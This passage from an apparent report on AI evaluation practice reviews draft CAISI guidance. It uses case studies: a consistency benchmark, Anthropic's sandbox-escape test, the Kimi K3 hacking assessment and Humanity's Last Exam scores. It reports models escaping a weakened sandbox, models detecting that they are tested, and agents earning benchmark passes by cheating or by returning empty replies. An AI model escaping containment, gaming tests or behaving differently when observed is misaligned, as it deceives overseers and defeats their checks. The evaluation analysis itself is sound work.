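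The number of trials should therefore depend on the purpose that the evaluator states under Practice 1.1. One trial on as many items as possible is reasonable for comparing average ability. If people will rely on the agent without checking its work, evaluators should run every task at least twice and report how often the results agree. CAISI could add this to the final version without changing the document's structure, and the addition would answer the strongest part of the Princeton objection.

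The Princeton researchers also asked for Practice 3.1 to have evaluators report whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks and how severe its failures are. Two customer service agents may both fail 10% of requests, but one gives up and apologizes while the other refunds the wrong customer. Their average scores and standard errors would be identical.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark whose main purpose is to measure consistency. Its name plays on the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, but its 544 questions are simple. They use text or images and cover 20 basic abilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, most benchmarks measure the limit of what models can do in areas such as mathematics and coding,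 while this one measures whether they get everyday questions and slight variations of them right every time.

Google reports that leading models have improved significantly on the benchmark over the past six months. A model that scores high on a single try can still be very inconsistent across repeated tries.

Suppose two models each answer 97% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try, and an evaluator then requires five correct answers out of five. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions, like agent A, would still score 97%, while a model with a 3% chance of failing each attempt at any question would score about 86%.

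A low consistency score on the real benchmark would not by itself show that a model fails at random, because Google also wants correct answers to slight variations of a question. A model might answer the same question the same way every time and still fail on a variant. Rabanser and colleagues treat these separately, as outcome consistency and prompt robustness, which makes their results easier to act on. Taking a majority of several answers can sometimes reduce randomness, but a model that reliably misreads one version of a picture will keep misreading it.

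Google is running a competition until 15 December for new everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If it adds those to the benchmark, later scores will probably understate how consistent the models are on everyday questions in general. Those scores also won't be comparable with the November scores unless evaluators rerun the older models on the updated benchmark.

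## November 2026: what published reports disclose, set against the draft

Outsiders usually know an evaluation only through its report. If the report gives only a score, they can't tell whether the evaluator chose a suitable benchmark, checked it for leaked answers or repeated every task. The last two practices in the draft deal with the report.

### Sharing results and limiting claims

Under Practice 3.2, evaluators publish the details of their protocol along with the results. According to the letter from Princeton University, CAISI advises them to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Aggregate statistics, such as an average score, summarize the whole test, while item-level results show how the model did on each question, which lets outsiders check more. CAISI also encourages evaluators to release transcripts, which allow further checks. It labels this an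 emerging practice.

| What the evaluator publishes | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|
| The score alone | See whether it is higher than another score |
| The settings | Judge whether two scores are comparable, and try to rerun the test |
| Item-level results | Recalculate the interval, compare models question by question, and look for faulty questions |
| Transcripts | Grade the answers again, and look for cheating, refusals and broken rules |

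Item-level results take almost no effort to publish. For a benchmark of 2,500 questions, they fit in a small spreadsheet with one row per question. An outsider could use it to calculate separate scores for subjects such as chemistry and history. A question that every strong model fails is also worth checking, because the answer key may be wrong.

The Princeton researchers want CAISI to treat transcripts as necessary for any serious safety evaluation of agents, as well as an aid to reproducibility. They could not have done their own search for broken rules with the scores alone.

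Under Practice 3.3, evaluators limit their conclusions to what the test supports. Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, shows how much the wording of those conclusions matters. The company gave several models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

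These figures support the claim that Mythos 5.2 escaped less often than Mythos 5.1 in this test. They don't show that it escaped less often than Opus 5.5, because chance could easily produce a gap of 0.2 points. They are also weak evidence about real-world conduct, since Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion of being in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict, which is the kind of qualification Practice 3.3 calls for.

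Such qualifications matter more as the audience widens. The Box Commons noted that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly use evaluation results, and asked CAISI to take these less technical readers into account. Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED) adds another disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which asks evaluators to state their relationship with the model's developer, because a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result.

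### Rerunning a test and reproducing a finding

People use "reproducibility" to mean two things. One is getting the same score when rerunning a test with the same code, questions, settings and model. The other is reaching the same conclusion, possibly with new questions, a new scaffold and new code.

Rerunning a benchmark can reveal a coding error or an undisclosed setting, but it repeats any flaw in the benchmark itself. The agent that scored 38% on τ-bench by returning empty replies would score 38% on every rerun. Only a different test of customer service would show that it can't do the job. But when a different test fails to reproduce a finding, the result is harder to interpret, because any of the many differences between the two tests could be the cause.

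A rerun's score can differ from the original by chance alone. If a model scores about 74% on 2,500 questions with one trial each, two runs should differ by less than about 2.5 points 95% of the time, even if the outcome on every question is as random as possible. A larger gap suggests that something else changed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

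Both kinds of check need access to the model, which its developer can withdraw. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to the model because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in a software company's documentation. The 319-page card stayed online, but during the suspension outsiders could neither rerun its tests nor check its findings on that model in another way. They could still have studied broader findings, such as how much web search helps strong models, on other models.

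After a model is withdrawn, an outsider with a full set of its transcripts could still grade its answers again, search for cheating, and estimate its score under a smaller token budget. They could not test it with reworded questions or more time.

A developer can also change a product without changing its name. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic sends requests blocked by Fable 5.2's safeguards to Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they concern biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. If Anthropic adjusted the filters again without announcing a new version, someone rerunning a biology benchmark would get answers from a different mixture of models and might conclude that Fable itself had changed. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the test date and the share of answers that came from the substitute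 model.

Models with downloadable weights avoid most of these problems, because anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy. But a comparison is still hard to reproduce if any model in it is hard to obtain, as CAISI's work on one Chinese model shows.

### CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. CAISI (2026) gives the results of two tests.

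ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. It records how far the model gets, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from the charts, as given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

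| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open weights) | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Weaknesses turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The first two rows show why Practice 3.2 recommends more than an average. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% but completed none of its attacks, so the score must give credit for partial progress. CAISI and AISI also published a chart of how many weaknesses each model took to each stage, which keeps readers from taking the score to mean that Kimi K3 completes a third of its attacks. Even zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

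The table below compares the assessment with the nine practices, based only on the published page. "Absent" means the page shows no sign of the practice, though the two institutes may still have followed it.

| Practice | Mark | Evidence on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Define objectives | Partly met | It names the abilities under test but not the decision that the results should inform |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Partly met | It describes both tests and gives a human time for the network, but does not discuss contamination, although the weaknesses in V8 are already known |
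| 2.1 Design the protocol | Partly met | It gives 10 attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens for the network, and the state of the safeguards, but no scaffold, tools or reasoning effort |
| 2.2 Write the code | Absent | It does not identify the evaluation code or its version |
| 2.3 Run and track | Absent | It gives no account of small first runs or of the logs |
| 2.4 Debug | Absent | It does not mention transcript review or checks for cheating |
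| 3.1 Analyze statistically | Partly met | It has 95% intervals for ExploitBench and the overall scale, but none for the network |
| 3.2 Share details and data | Partly met | It has averages and counts by stage, but no results for single tasks, no transcripts and no names for the US models |
| 3.3 Report qualified claims | Met | It calls the results preliminary and lists the ways in which the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one |

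The most damaging omission from the July page is the names of the US models, which Shen (2026) also pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Without the names, readers cannot tell how many models went into the average of 76.2%, whether they were similar to each other, or how they compare with models released since. CAISI's 69-page evaluation of DeepSeek named all seven of its models. It would be unreasonable to expect the same level of detail from the July page, since CAISI and AISI published it within a week and refer readers to earlier reports for the method behind their overall scale, but they could have included the names.

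AISI had earlier published results for the same simulated network with the models named, which supply a little of this missing information. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps. If the token limits were the same, Kimi K3's average of 17 puts it about level with Opus 4.6, a more informative comparison than its distance from an unnamed group.

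Outsiders can check only Kimi K3's results in the comparison. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, so others could run it on ExploitBench, which is public. They could not repeat the US results even if they knew the models' names, because the institutes switched off safeguards that the companies leave on for the public. Switching them off made the comparison fairer, since Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

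The claims are mostly careful. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, when directed to and given a way in. They added that the simulation has no active defenders, does not penalize actions that would set off alarms, and contains an intended route. But all ten attempts were on one test item, so they show fairly well how Kimi K3 does on this network and much less well how it would do on others.

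CAISI also disclosed a weakness in its overall scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance on a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. CAISI placed most models on the scale using many tasks from several areas of hacking, but Kimi K3's place depends on ExploitBench alone, so CAISI gave it a wider interval. That interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but probably not for the chance that Kimi K3 is relatively better or worse at other kinds of hacking, because its estimate used no data on them.

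CAISI updated the page on 12 August without listing what had changed. Anthropic handles this better. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it added a dated list of corrections at the front. The card had given the wrong reasoning effort for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and several charts had carried the wrong model's name. Anthropic also changed a name in the April card for Mythos Preview because readers could have confused its internal version of a capabilities index with the public leaderboard. Readers who had copied any of these details could see that they needed correcting.

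### Where Fable 5.2's 74.2% comes from

Developers' own scores reach far more readers than CAISI's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) launched its newest models on 9 November and reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The label "with tools" doesn't specify which tools the model had, how long it could work, who graded the answers or how many times it tried each question.

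The clearest guide to Anthropic's method is its April run of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 64.7% with tools. An online summary of that run, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives these settings:

| Setting | April 2026 run | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web search, retrieval of web pages, code execution, and code that can call the other tools | The model can look up facts and check calculations |
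| Token budget | Up to 3 million, with the model condensing its history every 50,000 | Far above the 64,000 that evaluators typically allow on this test |
| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | A model from the same company judges the answers |
| Leaked answers | Anthropic blocked known sites that discuss the benchmark, and Opus 4.6 read every transcript | Confirmed cases of copying counted as wrong |

This account of the protocol is fuller than the one CAISI and AISI gave for Kimi K3, and it includes the transcript review that CAISI recommended after its own experience in 2025. Its weakness is that one Anthropic model was both grader and reviewer. A check by people or by another company's model would make the score more convincing.

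Anthropic may have changed any of these settings before November. A change would matter because the scores with tools had barely moved for months. The June figures come from R&D World (2026), and the September figures come from Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's table.

| Model | Reported in | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 56.8% | 64.7% |
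| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 60.9% | 65.0% |

Fable 5.2 scored 9.2 points higher than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic ran each question once, the 95% interval for 74.2% is about 72.5% to 75.9%, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Either the model improved a great deal or the test changed, and the interval doesn't show which.

The token budget is one possible cause, since larger budgets helped models considerably on this benchmark in AISI's tests. But Anthropic's limit in April was already 3 million tokens, so raising it would probably have added only a few points.

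Safeguards are another. Many of the questions are about biology and chemistry, subjects that can set off Fable's filters. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran its set of benchmarks on Fable 5 in June, the safeguards rerouted about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. *The Batch*-style averages hide this, since a blocked question can count in several ways. Suppose the filters block 9% of the questions, the model gets 75% of the others right, and its substitute gets 60% of the blocked ones right. Its score is then

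- 68% if blocked questions count as failures
- 74% if the substitute's answers count
- 75% if the evaluator leaves the blocked questions out

In June, Fable 5's rankings depended on how testers handled its refusals. It refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the outside tests. It ranked first or close to first where Opus 4.8 answered in its place, and much lower where testers counted refusals as failures.

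Looser filters in November could therefore have raised Fable's score without any gain in knowledge, but the effect seems small in Anthropic's own tests. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the same model with different safeguards, scored 64.5% and 63.8% with tools. Most of the 9-point rise is probably a real improvement in the model or its use of tools.

An outside evaluator's score can differ considerably from the developer's on the same benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 53%, while Anthropic reported 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them. A buyer who compared one company's 53% with another's 64% might be comparing two ways of running the test.

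Anthropic's reports include some of the detail that Practices 3.1 to 3.3 call for. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described a slight drop on election questions as within the margin of error and said it had tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* gives the reasoning effort used for Fable 5.2's 49.1% score on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test. AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card has a section on METR's findings. Outside testing eases the conflict of interest that concerns ISED, although an outside test of one ability does not verify the developer's score on another.

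### How often settings are missing

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks to find out whether such gaps are typical. They first worked out what a good report should contain, using 52 papers that proposed practices or reporting standards for evaluations, chosen from 748 search results. Two people extracted 730 recommendations from these papers and classified them with close agreement. The researchers also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

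Like the draft, the resulting framework follows an evaluation from design to publication and includes many of the same recommendations. One of its five parts covers what happens to a test afterward, including whether the data stay available and who maintains them. This resembles the advice on repeat testing that The Box Commons could not find in the draft.

Reuel and colleagues then checked the results against a small set of details that anyone would need for a rerun, such as the temperature, the token limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. Their main findings were:

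| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one of these details | 96.5% |
| Details present in developers' reports, where an outside party had reported the same result | 0.0% |
| Details present in the matching outside reports | 16.6% |
| Typical share of the full framework documented for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with a score from only one party | 98.2% |
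| Groups of scores from several parties that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The last two rows matter most to someone who relies on published scores. Only one party has tested almost all pairings of a model and a benchmark, and where others have tested the same pairing, the scores differ noticeably about half the time. These differences don't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. For example, Fable 5's scores on Humanity's Last Exam differ by 11 points, mostly because the testers used different set-ups.

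The percentages for missing details are probably too high. Reuel and colleagues drew the results from a shared database, which converts other people's reports into a standard format. If a developer gives the temperature in a system card but nobody copied it into the database, it counts as missing. This would inflate the figures for developers more than for outside testers, whose software often produces logs that a program can convert. The 96.5% figure also includes any result missing even one detail. The study therefore shows that readers can rarely find the settings in one place, but it doesn't show that developers never disclose them.

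The researchers also suggest a better way to state a score, replacing the usual combination of model, benchmark and number with a path. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a statement of the model's accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, as measured by Artificial Analysis. The longer version is a qualified claim of the kind CAISI describes in Practice 3.3, and it keeps readers from comparing the number with a score on the full benchmark.

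Evaluators could also fill in a standard form. ISED expects them to use report templates more often and links to one by CAISI, though it warns that a rigid form could encourage gaming. Evaluators may not take up such forms, however. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted forms they must complete by hand, so their own system collects most of its information automatically.

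### What evaluators have reason to withhold

Some of the gaps are deliberate. ISED recommends openness by default, but with different levels of detail for different audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need everything, including the exact weaknesses testers found.

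The risk of contamination is a reason to withhold questions, answers and any transcripts that contain them. ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large part of a test to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training material. The argument is weaker for Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are already public. But releasing every transcript would still add thousands of worked answers to the web, and Anthropic would have to block more sites the next time it ran the test.

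Hazardous content is a stronger reason to withhold transcripts. Kimi K3's ExploitBench transcripts record attempts to exploit real vulnerabilities in a browser that billions of people use, and some people with older software may not have installed the fixes. For material like this, ISED advises evaluators to explain how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps to include invented examples.

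Commercial secrecy is mainly a concern for transcripts. Anthropic treats distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs, as a threat that its safeguards should counter, and a large archive of Claude's reasoning on difficult questions would be useful for distillation. A developer might also want to protect the scaffold behind a record score. It could give an independent body access to both the transcripts and the scaffold, as the STREAM standard (McCaslin et al.) recommends for dangerous details.

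Cost limits what evaluators can run more than what they can disclose. If Fable 5.2 used 3 million tokens on each of the 2,500 questions, nearly all of them input, one run would cost about $60,000 at Anthropic's list price of $8 per million. Real runs should cost much less, because most questions need fewer tokens. Five trials per question could still be too expensive for a university, and an outsider would have to pay as much to check the score. But once the run is paid for, adding the settings and an interval to the report takes an hour or two.

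These reasons can be applied to the details missing from the Kimi K3 assessment.

| Missing detail | Best reason to withhold it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | They contain attacks on real software |
| Full scaffold | It could help attackers, though a general description would not |
| Names of the US models | Possibly an agreement with their developers, although AISI had named models in earlier results for the same network |
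| Reasoning effort, and the token limit on ExploitBench | None is apparent |
| Whether anyone checked the transcripts for cheating | None is apparent |

Disclosing the items in the last two rows would have taken a sentence each. The check for cheating is especially important here because CAISI found unearned passes on another hacking benchmark in 2025.
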